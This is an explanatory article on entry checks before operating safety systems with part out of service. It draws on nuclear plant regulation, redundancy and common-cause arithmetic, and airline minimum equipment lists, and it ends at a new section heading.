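# Checks before running a safety system with reduced redundancy, in high-hazard industries and for AI

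## Degraded states, redundancy and faults that give no sign

Nuclear power plants, airlines and chemical plants sometimes choose to operate with part of a safety system out of service, for example while a pump is dismantled or a technician has bypassed a sensor to test it. A *degraded state* is operation with part of a safety system out of service or below its required performance. Before staff deliberately enter a degraded state by taking equipment out of service, they usually have to complete a procedure called an *entry check*.

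These checks are needed because most safety equipment sits idle most of the time. An emergency pump may go months between *demands*, the events that require it to run, and during that time a pump that would fail looks the same as one that would work. *Silent degradation* is loss of protection that gives no sign until a test or a real demand reveals it. An entry check should stop people from switching off one safeguard when the other has already failed without anyone knowing. Companies that develop AI systems have a version of the same problem, since they sometimes run models with monitors or filters switched off, either by choice or without noticing.

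### A cooling system with two trains

A reactor might have two emergency cooling pumps, each with its own motor, valves, pipes and power supply, and each able to cool the reactor alone. A pump and its supporting equipment form a *train*. Having more than one independent means of performing the same safety function is called *redundancy*.

Suppose each train would fail on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both trains fail together on one demand in 10,000. When one train is out for maintenance, the plant depends on a single pump, and the chance of having no cooling when it is needed rises a hundredfold, to one in 100. Nothing has broken, and the gauges on the remaining train show the same readings as before.

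The figure of one in 10,000 is a best case, because real trains are never fully independent. According to *Common causes of failure*, in the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *N* identical devices that each fail with probability *p* should all fail together with probability *p*^*N*, but in practice adding more devices can't keep lowering the risk. Some causes disable several devices at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. *Common cause failures*, an online textbook chapter, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance among the typical causes. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that such failures are rare in nuclear plants but can significantly affect whether safety systems work.

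A train also includes more than the pump. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defined a working train in a letter to all of them, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980). Equipment counts as "operable" only if everything it relies on can also perform its function, including instruments, controls, cooling water, lubrication, and both normal and emergency power. A pump in perfect condition may therefore not count as operable if its emergency generator, in another building, has failed.

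The "single failure criterion" in the letter's title is the design rule behind redundancy. It requires a safety system to still work after any one component fails. A plant with one of two trains out of service no longer meets that rule. The NRC allows this for a limited period and described it as a "temporary relaxation" of the criterion. In one of its examples, a plant with two emergency diesel generators may run for 72 hours with one of them out of service. This period is the *allowed time*. If it expires before the equipment works again, the plant must shut down.

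### Why anyone would remove a train on purpose

Testing is one reason a safety system enters a degraded state, usually briefly. Staff can't learn much about an idle pump without running it, so they need tests to find faults that give no sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a plain-language guide from an American advocacy group, gives the example of the emergency diesel generator. The plant's operating rules set how often staff must test it and what result counts as a pass. But some tests put a train into a configuration from which it could not respond to an emergency.

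Plants also take a train out of service for maintenance and repair, since fixing a leaking seal or replacing a bearing means taking the train apart. In its guidance on how plants should report lost hours, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2001), the American industry's trade association, observed that well-managed planned work can have a net benefit because it cuts the hours lost to breakdowns and undetected faults. If that is right, a flat ban on deliberate degraded states would backfire, because plants would keep both trains nominally in service while knowing less and less about whether either one worked.

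The disputed reason for running with reduced redundancy is keeping to a schedule. An airline flies with a broken part to keep to its timetable. A nuclear plant that overhauls a diesel generator at full power has less to do during its next shutdown, when work piles up. According to NEI, some American plants had obtained permission by 2001 to keep equipment out of service for longer, so that they could do maintenance at power that they had previously done while shut down.

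The NRC's standard explanatory text accepts testing, maintenance, repair and the investigation of problems as grounds for deliberate entry, and warns against entry for "operational convenience". In *Definition of "Operational Convenience"*, the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, objected to how inspectors had used that phrase. It argued that the 1987 original was aimed only at the routine, voluntary removal of redundant equipment when an alternative would have kept that equipment working. On that reading, a scheduling motive is acceptable in itself. The industry has an obvious interest in the narrower reading, but the 1987 wording does seem to support it.

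NEI noted that some nuclear plants are designed with extra trains, so that staff can maintain one while the reactor is at power and still satisfy the single failure criterion.

### Deliberate, forced and hidden

A plant can lose a train in three quite different ways, and American plants reported their lost hours in categories that closely match these.

A **deliberate** degraded state begins when staff take equipment out of service for planned work. They choose when it starts and know when it ends. NEI's term was "planned unavailable hours".

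A **forced** degraded state follows an unplanned failure that is immediately apparent. In a draft of the same guidance, NEI (2001) gave the examples of a feedwater pump that trips while running and a standby component that loses control power and sets off an alarm in the control room. The repair clock starts at once.

A **hidden** degraded state is one that nobody knows about. For example, someone may leave a valve in the wrong position after a job, or a part may seize in a pump that has not run for months. NEI called the time between the failure and its discovery "fault exposure hours".

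When staff discover that a pump has failed, they may not know when it failed, which makes its undetected downtime hard to count. NEI called it improper to assume that the pump failed on the day of discovery, because that ignores what may have been a long period without protection. Its rule of thumb was to count half the time since the last successful test, which gives 8,760 hours, or one year, for a pump that last passed 24 months ago. Under the November 2001 revision, however, plants entered these estimates only in a comment field, so the calculated indicator of safety system unavailability left out much of the undetected downtime.

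One piece of equipment can pass through several of these states. The misplaced valve is a hidden problem until an inspector notices it, and the plant is then in a forced state until someone reopens the valve. It is worse when a known outage becomes a hidden one, as when staff finish a planned job and believe they have restored the train but have left it unable to start.

### When a planned outage meets a hidden fault

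A plant with two cooling trains, A and B, can survive the loss of either one. If staff take A out of service while B is healthy, the plant has one working train and staff know it. If B has failed silently while A is healthy, the plant also has one working train, but staff believe it has two. If staff take A out after B has failed silently, the plant has no cooling, while everyone in the control room believes that one train still works.

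If B has already failed unnoticed, taking A out removes the only thing that made the fault harmless. If the chance of such a failure in B is one in 100, about one planned outage in every 100 leaves the plant unprotected for the whole job, and that job would look the same as any other.

A deliberate degraded state has one advantage over forced and hidden ones, which begin without warning. Someone can inspect B before a planned outage starts.

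American regulators made that check compulsory in 1979. After the Three Mile Island accident that March, which happened with both auxiliary feedwater trains blocked, the NRC sent other plants a list of actions. The relevant item, in the NRC's *Review of Operational Errors And System Misalignments* (1979), required them to change their maintenance and test procedures. Staff had to verify the redundant system, by test or inspection, before removing any safety system from service, verify each system when it returned to service, and explicitly tell the reactor operators both times.

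Less than eight months later, on 27 November 1979, an event at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania showed how easily the check could be missed. The reactor was running at about 30% power. At around 6:30 a.m., staff took one emergency diesel generator out of service for routine maintenance. It supplied backup power to one of two valves through which the emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank. At 8:30, staff took the other valve out of service for maintenance too. For two hours, neither valve could have opened in an accident combined with a loss of outside power. The NRC's account appears behind an unrelated notice, *Inadequate Design of Safety-Related Heat Exchangers* (1979).

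Both outages at Beaver Valley were deliberate, and no equipment had broken. Somebody at the plant knew about each outage, but nobody had considered the generator and the valve together. The NRC proposed a fine of $5,000 and ordered the plant to obtain "redundant independent verification" of its remaining safety equipment whenever it intentionally removed any. At the end of the year, the NRC described the case in *Control of Maintenance and Essential Equipment* (1979), which it sent to every utility with a reactor or a permit to build one, and told them to review their own procedures.

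### The seven parts of an entry check

Industries use different forms and different names, but a complete entry check has the same parts in roughly the same order.

1. **Name the state.** Staff write down exactly which equipment will be out, and what else stops working with it. Under the NRC's definition of "operable", naming the Beaver Valley generator should have meant naming the valve too. A humbler version of this step appears in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' advice to process plants, AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018): label the equipment, so that people bypass only the device they meant to.

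2. **Confirm that it is permitted.** Staff compare the state with a list of *reduced-margin conditions*, meaning degraded states that somebody has described in advance along with their limits, or else they ask for a decision on the particular case. Some states are off the list. The NRC gave the example of a pressurised water reactor that loses both containment spray systems. It must begin a staged shutdown and reach hot standby within an hour. The condition of the plant matters as well, and AIChE advises caution about issuing bypass permits while a process is unstable.

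3. **Verify what remains.** This is the step that goes after hidden faults. Staff can review logs, inspect valve positions or run the remaining train. These are not equally good. A look through the records could have caught the Beaver Valley conflict, but no record shows a seized pump that nobody has tried to start.

4. **Add compensating measures.** These are temporary protections that replace some of what the plant is about to lose, such as a portable detector or a person standing by a valve. They need checking too: where staff choose an automatic device as a stopgap just before the job, AIChE wants them to inspect it and prove that it works first. NEI was strict about people. A plant could count a train under test as available on the strength of a local operator only if that operator stayed at the right spot throughout, with a written procedure of one or a few simple actions and nothing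 to diagnose or repair.

5. **Obtain authorisation.** Someone with the authority to refuse reviews the case and signs, and the control room hears about it. The weak point is haste. AIChE warns that time pressure on the people who issue permits can produce a "seems OK to proceed" mindset, and associates it with more frequent breakdowns of the process.

6. **Start the clock.** The allowed time begins when the equipment goes out. At its end the operator must have repaired the equipment, shut down, or taken a fresh decision.

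7. **Restore the equipment and prove that it works.** Putting the valves back is only half of this; the *return-to-service check* is the proof. In NEI's accounting, if a test after maintenance showed that a train could not do its work, all the hours since its supposed return became unavailable hours. Without such a test, a deliberate state can turn into a hidden one, and the next entry check will start from a false belief about what remains.

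Verifying what remains is by far the most demanding of these steps in a large plant. The NRC explained that its limits for each system dealt mostly with single outages, because there were too many possible combinations to list. For unlisted combinations, it relied on the broad definition of "operable" and on staff reviewing the plant's records before they removed anything.

### Administrative and engineered controls

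A person with a logbook is an *administrative control*, which works only if people follow the procedure. An *engineered control* acts through the equipment. At Beaver Valley, this might have been an interlock that kept the second valve in service while the generator was out. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a workplace safety guide, lists interlocks as engineering controls, along with machine guards and guardrails.

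Safety engineers usually rank administrative controls as weaker than engineering controls. Most of them learn a five-level ranking, which *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's workplace safety research institute, NIOSH, gives in order of preference: elimination of the hazard, substitution of something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. NIOSH puts engineering controls above administrative ones because they work "without significant human interaction", whereas administrative controls take continual effort from workers and their supervisors.

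An entry check is an administrative control, and it can degrade without any sign, just like the pump it is supposed to protect. A technician who has verified the other train 200 times can tick the box the next time without walking over to it, and the form will look the same.

This ranking is a sensible default, and NIOSH supports it with an argument about mechanism rather than measured failure rates. Interlocks also fail, sometimes without a sign, and bypassing one for maintenance is itself a situation that calls for an entry check. Hardware also can't easily evaluate a combination of outages that its designers didn't anticipate.

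Many of the better arrangements combine automatic and human control. For safeguards that get in the way during start-up, AIChE recommends an automatic inhibit in place of a manual bypass. The control system suspends the safeguard only when preset conditions hold, and a timer restores it after a fixed period. This automates two steps of the entry check, giving permission and limiting the duration. Where a manual bypass has to stay, AIChE recommends locking the bypass valve and controlling access to the key, though a person still has to decide who gets the key.

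## Testing what remains before removing the rest

Verifying the remaining train is the part of an entry check with a benefit that engineers can estimate using simple arithmetic. They need to know only how often an idle train fails unnoticed and how long staff wait between tests.

### What a test just before the outage gains

If a train has a hidden failure rate *L* and is tested every *T* hours, the probability that it has failed *t* hours after passing a test is 1 − e^(−*Lt*), or about *Lt* when *Lt* is small. This probability rises almost linearly from zero just after one test to about *LT* just before the next, so its average is about *LT*/2. This average is the train's *unavailability*, the probability that it would not work if needed at a random time.

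If staff test two independent trains at the same time, the probability that both have failed *t* hours later is (*Lt*)². The average of *t*² over the interval is *T*²/3, so the pair has an average unavailability of (*LT*)²/3. This is a little higher than the square of *LT*/2, because both trains' failure probabilities peak at the same moment, just before the tests.

Suppose each train has one hidden failure per 100,000 hours (*L* = 0.00001 per hour) and staff test it monthly (*T* = 720 hours). Then *LT* is 0.0072, so one train has an unavailability of 0.0036 and the pair has about 0.000017. Removing one train makes the system roughly 200 times more likely to fail when needed.

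If staff test the remaining train just before a 72-hour outage, its failure probability starts near zero and reaches only 0.00072 by the end. The average is 0.00036, a tenth of what it would be without the test. Whatever the failure rate, the test reduces the average by a factor equal to the normal test interval divided by the length of the outage, here 720 hours divided by 72. Before a 15-day outage, the same test would only halve the average.

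### Shared causes and the beta factor

The figure of 0.000017 leaves out common-cause failures. The simplest correction is the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each train's failures, β, is of this kind. The pair's unavailability then has two parts:

((1 − β)*LT*)²/3 + β*LT*/2

The left-hand term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the right-hand term covers failures with a shared cause. With β at 5%, the terms are about 0.000016 and 0.00018, which add up to about 0.0002. Shared causes account for one in 20 failures of each train, but more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both trains fail.

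| Configuration | Independent trains | 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains, tested together monthly | 0.000017 | 0.0002 |
| One train, tested monthly | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| One train, tested just before a 72-hour outage | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |

If the trains' failures are not assumed to be independent, removing one train makes the system about 18 times as likely to fail on demand, rather than 200 times. This doesn't make the outage any safer, since a single train still has an unavailability of 0.0036. The ratio is smaller because the intact pair fails closer to once in 5,000 demands than once in 58,000. An engineer who assumes independence overstates both the original protection and how much of it the plant loses. If the remaining train is tested just before the outage, it is less than twice as likely to fail as the intact pair.

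The 5% is only illustrative. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) describes the alpha-factor model, a more flexible alternative, as one of the standard models at American nuclear plants. The model's estimates depend on whether staff test the trains together or at staggered times. If staff test the trains two weeks apart, and check the second whenever the first shows a fault, a shared fault stays hidden for half as long on average as it would if they tested both together. Neither model helps much with causes that affect different systems at once. According to the NRC, analysts usually model common causes only among redundant components within one system, because that is how the industry collects the data.

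### Tests that miss faults

These figures all assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90% of faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until a fuller test every 18 months. Those hidden faults alone give the train an average unavailability of about 0.0066. Repeating the monthly test just before an outage then lowers total unavailability from about 0.0098 to 0.0069, a 30% reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction for a perfect test.

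Emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps when the grid fails, show how large that gap can be. In the simplest test in the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the generator has to start and reach a steady voltage and frequency with no load. A separate monthly test runs it under load for an hour. Plants normally do a 24-hour run and a simulated emergency, in which equipment connects automatically, only once every 18 months.

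Passing these tests may be weak evidence that equipment will work in a real emergency. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) reports a large difference between two estimates of diesel generator reliability in a follow-up at two plants. One estimate used load-run tests and unplanned demands, and the other was the plant's own figure from its last 100 tests and demands. The report presents this difference as confirmation of an earlier finding that prescribed tests may not focus on the main causes of failure in real demands.

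Sometimes a test can't measure what it is supposed to. In 2024, NRC inspectors found that a plant had run a diesel fast-start test without the instruments needed to verify the start time. Checking old records can't always replace running a test. Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, reported from assessments of process plants that poor maintenance procedures can leave test records missing or severely lacking.

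### Tests that do harm

A test can also break the equipment. In *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), the NRC told plants that frequent cold, fast starts were wearing out diesel engines prematurely. According to an NRC notice on damaged diesels, Detroit Edison attributed an engine failure at its Fermi plant to poor lubrication during fast starts.

Rapid loading during tests was the leading cause of accelerated diesel wear, according to a 1992 NRC staff study that the Comanche Peak plant attached to a licence request, *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994). The study reported piston rings and cylinder liners wearing up to 40 times faster than normal. It also cited an industry count of 585 failures among 136 diesels between January 1979 and early 1983, of which 70 (12%) were related to testing.

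Lubricating the engine first and loading it gradually is gentler on the engine but makes the test less informative, because in a real emergency the loads arrive within about a minute. The staff's compromise was to load gradually in routine tests and keep fast loading for the test at each refuelling.

Staff can also leave a healthy train unable to start, for example by failing to reopen a valve after the test. In the worked example, the pre-entry test lowers the remaining train's unavailability by 0.0032. If more than about one test in 300 leaves the train disabled and nobody notices, the test does more harm than good. A person resetting valves and switches could plausibly make mistakes that often, so the test needs its own return-to-service check.

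It is safer to test train B and return it to standby before dismantling train A. If train A is already dismantled, a test that makes train B unavailable leaves the plant with neither train. The NRC's standard specifications allow the loaded diesel test on only one generator at a time and require a periodic check that an emergency signal overrides test mode.

Testing more often makes this worse. Suppose each test puts a train out of action for an hour. Monthly tests then add about 0.0014 to the average unavailability of 0.0036. Daily tests leave almost no hidden faults, but they take the train out for one hour in every 24, which raises its unavailability to about 0.04.

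### The rule for diesel generators

Some older American plants had requirements of this kind. When one safety system failed, staff had to test its twin and several apparently unrelated systems, sometimes daily, until they had repaired the failed one. In 1988 the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant analysed this "alternate testing", weighing the hidden faults that extra tests would catch against the time lost to testing and to repairs the tests made necessary. *Affected Technical Specification Pages* records that daily testing made the core spray system, which cools the reactor in an accident, at least four times as unavailable as monthly testing did, and the diesels about three times as unavailable.

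The company had a motive to favor this result because it was asking for permission to test less, and NRC staff were still reviewing its request when they wrote their study. The result is plausible, though, and fits the arithmetic above. It is evidence against repeating the test daily, but it has little bearing on a single test before a planned outage.

The staff recommended dropping alternate testing at all plants. When one diesel generator failed, they wanted the plant to test the other once within eight hours, unless it could show that the two shared no cause of failure. Some plants had been starting the other diesel within an hour and then every eight hours. But the NRC's *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993) concluded that most testing at power was important and that only a small fraction of test intervals should be relaxed.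 The NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) let plants end the extra tests of failure-prone diesels, provided they adopted a maintenance programme that traced each failure to its root cause.

The resulting rule is in the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a reactor's licence. Under the NRC's standard version, when one of two diesel generators is inoperable, operators must check the connection to the grid within an hour and every eight hours after that. They must also check for the Beaver Valley combination, in which one train has lost its generator and the matching equipment on the other train is also out of service. Within a set time, typically 24 hours, they must either determine that no common cause has disabled the other generator or start it.

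The NRC's *AC Sources* (2001), an official explanation of the rule for another reactor type, explains that operators can avoid unnecessary tests by ruling out a common cause. If they find the same fault in the other diesel, they must declare that one inoperable too, and a much shorter time limit applies. If they can't rule the fault out, a successful start of the other diesel is enough.

An unexpected failure deserves this attention because its cause may also have disabled the other train. In the worked example, the beta-factor model gives a 0.36% chance that train B is in a failed state at a random moment. Once staff discover that train A has failed, that chance rises to about 5.4%, 15 times as high, even though B's condition has not changed.

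*Compliance and Safety Concerns* (Technical Specifications Task Force, 2011) sets out industry's objection to the 24-hour limit. Staff may not know within a day why a diesel failed, so they have to assume the most likely cause. If they learn at hour 30 that they were wrong, the plant must begin shutting down, even if the other diesel works and 42 hours of repair time remain. To avoid this, some plants had begun running the other diesel every time one failed. The group added, correctly, that a successful start doesn't rule out a shared fault, since a worn bearing may last through one start and fail at the next.

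Its statistics are less convincing. The group estimated that American plants had entered this condition about 14,000 times in five years, and found only one case in which the required test revealed that the second diesel had also failed. The two failures had no common cause. But the group didn't count how many entries led to a test. If all of them had, and diesels failed even one start in 200, the tests would have found about 70 failures. Presumably operators resolved most entries by analysis or finished the work before a test was due. The figures are some evidence that shared failures are rare, but they can't be used to estimate how many hidden faults a test before every outage would catch. The NRC's later standard text still contains the 24-hour limit and both options.

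For planned work, the rule is weaker than it looks. It lets staff do the check after taking the diesel out of service, whereas the 1979 rule that followed Three Mile Island required verification before removal. When staff take a healthy diesel out for an overhaul, nothing has failed, so they can easily rule out a common cause. The 1992 study recommended exempting planned maintenance from the extra test. The exemption makes sense for shared causes, but it leaves the regular monthly test as the main defence against an ordinary hidden fault in the other diesel.

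### Protected equipment

A test shows only that the remaining train worked at that moment, and somebody can still disable it during the outage. The two trains often look alike and may sit in adjoining rooms, so a crew sent to work on train A can open a breaker on train B by mistake. In the worked example, such a mistake at the start of one outage in 1,000 would add more risk than all the other hidden faults that might develop in a freshly tested train over 72 hours.

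Nuclear plants guard against this by designating the remaining train as *protected equipment*. Operators list the components the plant now depends on, including their power supplies and cooling water. They hang signs on doors and control switches, block access routes with chains or portable barriers, and forbid work inside without the shift supervisor's permission. They may also postpone work elsewhere that could create a need for the remaining train to operate, such as switchyard maintenance while a diesel generator is out of service.

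The NRC's standard specifications contain a related requirement for plants that calculate their own, longer allowed times. After an unexpected failure, such a plant may reach the normal time limit before it has finished checking similar equipment for the same fault. It must then either include the higher chance of a common-cause failure in its calculation or take extra measures to support the redundant equipment and, where practicable, make demands less likely. Signs and barriers are a cheap way to provide that support, though the text doesn't prescribe them.

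Barriers are administrative controls, and a crew can step over a chain. They also don't reveal or correct an existing fault, and a barrier around a seized pump makes it less likely that anyone will notice the problem. Staff therefore need to test the remaining train first and put up the barriers immediately afterwards, because the test won't detect a mistake made in between and the barriers won't prevent it.

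## A list approved in advance: dispatching aircraft with inoperative equipment

Unlike nuclear plants, airlines rarely plan their degraded states. A part fails, often shortly before a flight, and the airline has to decide whether the aircraft can fly before the part is repaired. Taking off with the fault is still a deliberate choice, so airlines need an entry check that staff can complete quickly. They use a *minimum equipment list*, which sets out the equipment that may be inoperative and the conditions for flying without it.

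The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, requires an aircraft to match its certified design, with everything working. An approved list of equipment that may be inoperative counts as a change to that design. Under the FAA's current guidance for airlines, *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), any equipment that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the list. The list omits wings, engines and landing gear because they are obviously essential. If an airline relies on an entry without meeting all its conditions, the aircraft is not airworthy.

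The FAA allows exceptions because no single flight needs every piece of equipment. An aircraft that stays out of icing conditions can do without de-icing equipment, and one that flies only by day may not need a landing light. These restrictions keep the aircraft out of situations where it would need the inoperative equipment. Nuclear plant operators have much less room to do this, since they can't choose when a pipe will break.

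### From the master list to the airline's list

Each aircraft type has a *master minimum equipment list*. The manufacturer proposes it, and a board of FAA inspectors, engineers and other specialists develops it, usually while the FAA is first certifying the aircraft. Each airline then writes a list for its own aircraft and routes, and an FAA inspector approves it. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser. If the airline leaves out an item that the master list includes, that item must work.

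Master lists are often vague because they serve many kinds of operator. The FAA doesn't let an airline copy phrases such as "as required by" the regulations, and expects a specific limit instead, such as staying below 24,000 feet. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the example of a Gulfstream business jet whose master list permits radio failures in a long sentence about regulations and five electrical supplies. One operator's list replaces this with a rule that a captain can apply at the gate without interpreting a regulation. Radio 1 must work, and radios 2 and 3 may both be out only if the aircraft stays within 30 minutes or 100 nautical miles of shore.

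Private operators may use the master list directly, together with a document containing their own procedures. Pilots need both to know whether a fault is permissible and what to do about it. The FAA's *Revised Minimum Equipment List (MEL) LOA D095 and LOA D195 Templates* (2025) renamed this kind of approval to emphasise the procedures document. According to AOPA, some operators had not prepared or carried proper procedures, or their crews didn't know where to find them, and this had set off a dispute with European authorities.

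Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to handle the board's administrative work and publish the master list themselves. The FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)* (2026) reports that this has made lists available sooner. The FAA still oversees the process and approves the result, but the company that proposes the exceptions now also manages the paperwork for reviewing them, which makes the FAA's scrutiny more important.

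### How an item earns its place

Anyone proposing a new exception must explain what the equipment does, what would take over its function, and how flying without it would affect the crew's workload and the aircraft's capability in an emergency. The proposer must also identify the "next most critical failure", meaning the further failure that would matter most if the first item had already failed. The FAA's standard list of required information doesn't include a failure probability, although the agency can ask for more information.

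Workload matters because pilots often do the work of the inoperative equipment themselves. If automatic pressurisation control fails on a Phenom 100, a small business jet, the pilots can control cabin pressure by hand. AOPA reports that the aircraft must then carry a crew of two and stay at or below 25,000 feet. One of the required procedures, confirming the pressure indications, takes four steps.

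A 2026 dispute over the Boeing 737 list concerned what happens if the remaining equipment also fails. A new entry allowed flights without passengers to carry up to 19 people with only one working escape slide. In the FAA's *Final Comment Log* (2026), the pilots' union ALPA objected that a fire or a collapsed landing gear could make that slide unusable. The entry requires everyone to have a clear path to a working exit, but ALPA argued that nobody can count on this in a real evacuation. The FAA kept the entry, replying in one line that the conditions followed its existing policy letter. This doesn't answer the objection.

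### One fault, from report to departure

Suppose one of a 737-800's two thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, doesn't deploy on landing. The captain records the fault in the aircraft's logbook. A mechanic then has to find out what failed, because a broken reverser and a broken reverser warning light have separate entries on the approved list.

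The reverser's entry in the FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the 737 gives two as the number installed and one as the number required for departure. It carries two marks:

- **(M)** means that someone, normally a mechanic, must complete a maintenance procedure before the flight. Here the mechanic locks the reverser in the forward-thrust position so that it can't deploy in the air.
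- **(O)** means that someone, normally the flight crew, must follow an operating procedure when planning or flying. Here they adjust the performance calculations, which can mean carrying less weight or using a longer runway.

The master list gives only these conditions. The detailed steps are in the airline's manuals, which may draw on a Boeing guide. The mechanic attaches a placard marking the reverser as inoperative and records the deferral so that the airline can track the repair date.

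Next, a dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, revises the flight plan and adds the fault to the dispatch release, the document that sets the conditions for the flight. The captain reviews the entry and accepts the aircraft. Pilots must have direct access to the list before takeoff, and the FAA doesn't accept having it read to them over the radio. The airline, the dispatcher and the captain are all responsible for making sure the aircraft is airworthy.

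The entry specifies no special test of the other reverser. This is less worrying than it would be for an emergency pump, because crews use reversers routinely and would probably notice a failure on landing. Some entries call for a test where a fault could stay hidden. On the oldest 737s, if the light that shows whether a fuel heater valve is open doesn't work, the airline must either verify before each departure that the valve works or keep the fuel at or above 0 °C.

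### Repair deadlines

Every entry has a repair category, which sets the allowed time. The FAA excludes the day of discovery when it counts calendar days.

| Category | Repair deadline | Example from the 737 list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated in the entry | Pressure relief panels in the cockpit door: 2 days on which the aircraft flies |
| B | 3 calendar days | One engine's oil quantity indicator |
| C | 10 calendar days | One thrust reverser |
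| D | 120 calendar days | Device for holding the cockpit door open |

If the captain recorded the reverser fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline would have until the end of 5 February to repair it. The airline can extend a B or C deadline once on its own authority, by no more than the original period, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. The reverser could therefore stay locked for 20 days before the airline needed the FAA's permission. Further extensions need the FAA's approval, as does any extension of a category A or D deadline. The FAA can refuse to let an airline extend its own deadlines if the FAA sees evidence of abuse.

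Some entries give an airline more time if it restricts its routes. Each engine on most 737s has a left and a right ignition system. The airline may fly with one left system out for three days, or with both left systems out for 10 days if it avoids extended routes far from a diversion airport. Either way, the right system on any affected engine must work. The categories are still coarse, because three fixed periods cover most of the list regardless of how reliable each backup is.

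### When a fault appears after pushback

A fault is most awkward when it appears between the gate and the runway, because the airline would lose its departure slot if the aircraft returned. The list still applies until the pilot adds power to take off. In 2011 the FAA found that its instructions to inspectors conflicted with the regulation on this point, although its lawyers had explained the regulation in 1997. The FAA's *Special Emphasis Review* (2011) told inspectors to check every airline's procedures and have any that conflicted with the regulation corrected.

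Under the rule, the captain must contact the dispatcher and the maintenance organisation. If the item isn't on the list, or the weather or fuel load makes the fault unsafe, the aircraft returns for repair. If the item is on the list but needs a mechanic, as the reverser does, the aircraft normally returns for that work. For some simpler faults, the crew may complete an approved procedure where they are and continue. They need a new dispatch release if the fault changes the flight plan.

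The FAA doesn't allow mechanics to talk pilots through open-ended troubleshooting by radio, only through steps specified in the airline's approved procedures. This stops a crew under time pressure from finding a convenient explanation for a warning light.

After takeoff, the pilots use the flight manual and emergency checklists. The airline must still repair or defer the fault before the next takeoff.

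### Several faults at once

The list mostly deals with faults one at a time. A list of 300 items has 44,850 possible pairs, too many for a board to review individually. The NRC had the same difficulty with combinations of nuclear equipment.

Some entries cover known connections between items. The low oil pressure warning for a 737 engine may be inoperative only if that engine's oil pressure, temperature and quantity indicators work. The list also uses the phrase "considered inoperative" for a working item that depends on a failed one. Staff must treat the working item as broken and apply its conditions too.

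For other combinations, the FAA tells staff to be aware of how several faults might interact with each other and with a further failure in flight. It also expects supervisors to review the number of deferred repairs on each aircraft, but its guidance sets no general maximum. The dispatcher and captain therefore have to notice a dangerous combination themselves, much as staff at Beaver Valley should have recognized the link between the generator and the valve.

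Reviewers can also miss connections between items on the list. The 737 has two inertial reference systems, which track its position and orientation, and for decades the list allowed airlines to fly with one out. The procedure required the crew to switch off the failed unit. According to the FAA, this always turns on a warning light for a different system, speed trim. An earlier revision had removed permission to fly with either speed trim or its warning light out, so following the procedure produced a fault that the list did not permit. The contradiction lasted at least from November 2022 until the FAA deleted the entry in April 2026.

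Alaska Airlines opposed the deletion. It cited more than 40 years of safe use and offered to accept a limit of one to three flights. It also said airlines very rarely used the entry, which makes the safety record weaker evidence than its length suggests.

### The case for deciding in advance

With a list, the hardest judgement, whether an aircraft can fly safely with a particular item inoperative, is made long before departure. The people who write an entry don't have passengers waiting, and they can consult engineers and pilots who would be hard to reach ten minutes before a flight. Every captain at an airline then follows the same entry. The list is meant to avoid the kind of rushed decision that AIChE warns about with permits in process plants.

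A failed light in one of the autopilot's engagement switches could easily be dismissed at the gate as a burnt-out bulb. In the 737 comments, Southwest Airlines questioned why crews couldn't use the autopilot for an approach when only that light had failed, since another display also shows that the autopilot is engaged. The reply in the FAA log was that the crew couldn't be sure both autopilots were working.

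Commercial pressure still affects the list, but earlier in the process. One stated purpose of the 2026 revision was "to increase dispatch flexibility", and many of the airlines' comments sought looser conditions. Alaska Airlines, however, asked for an extra operating procedure when an aircraft flies without its auxiliary power unit, because removing the unit changes the aircraft's balance, and the FAA added one. But other people can see the arguments and object while the list is being revised. The FAA's guidance gives no figures comparing lists with case-by-case decisions, so the argument for lists rests on this reasoning rather than on measured results.

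### When the diagnosis is wrong

The board's judgement applies only to the fault it considered. If a mechanic misidentifies the fault, the airline can meet every condition of an entry and still fly the aircraft in a state that nobody reviewed. Before Spanair flight 5022 crashed in 2008, for example, mechanics had used the list to disconnect an overheating sensor heater without finding out why it was on.

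Misdiagnosis is a particular risk with warning systems, because a fuel filter warning can mean either that the filter is blocked or that the warning system is faulty. The 737 entry allows the aircraft to fly only if a mechanic verifies that the fault is in the warning system. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 such warnings are genuine, and the mechanic's test wrongly attributes 5% of those to the warning system. Five aircraft would then leave with a blocked filter, and their warnings could be ignored for up to 10 days.

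For a similar oil filter warning, the FAA list also requires someone to inspect the filter for contamination on each day the aircraft flies, which should reveal a wrong diagnosis sooner.

The entry for the reverser warning light depends even less on a correct diagnosis. The mechanic must lock the reverser even if only the light seems to have failed, so a mistake about which one is broken can't leave a faulty reverser free to deploy in flight.

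## A time limit and a risk calculation: maintenance at operating nuclear plants

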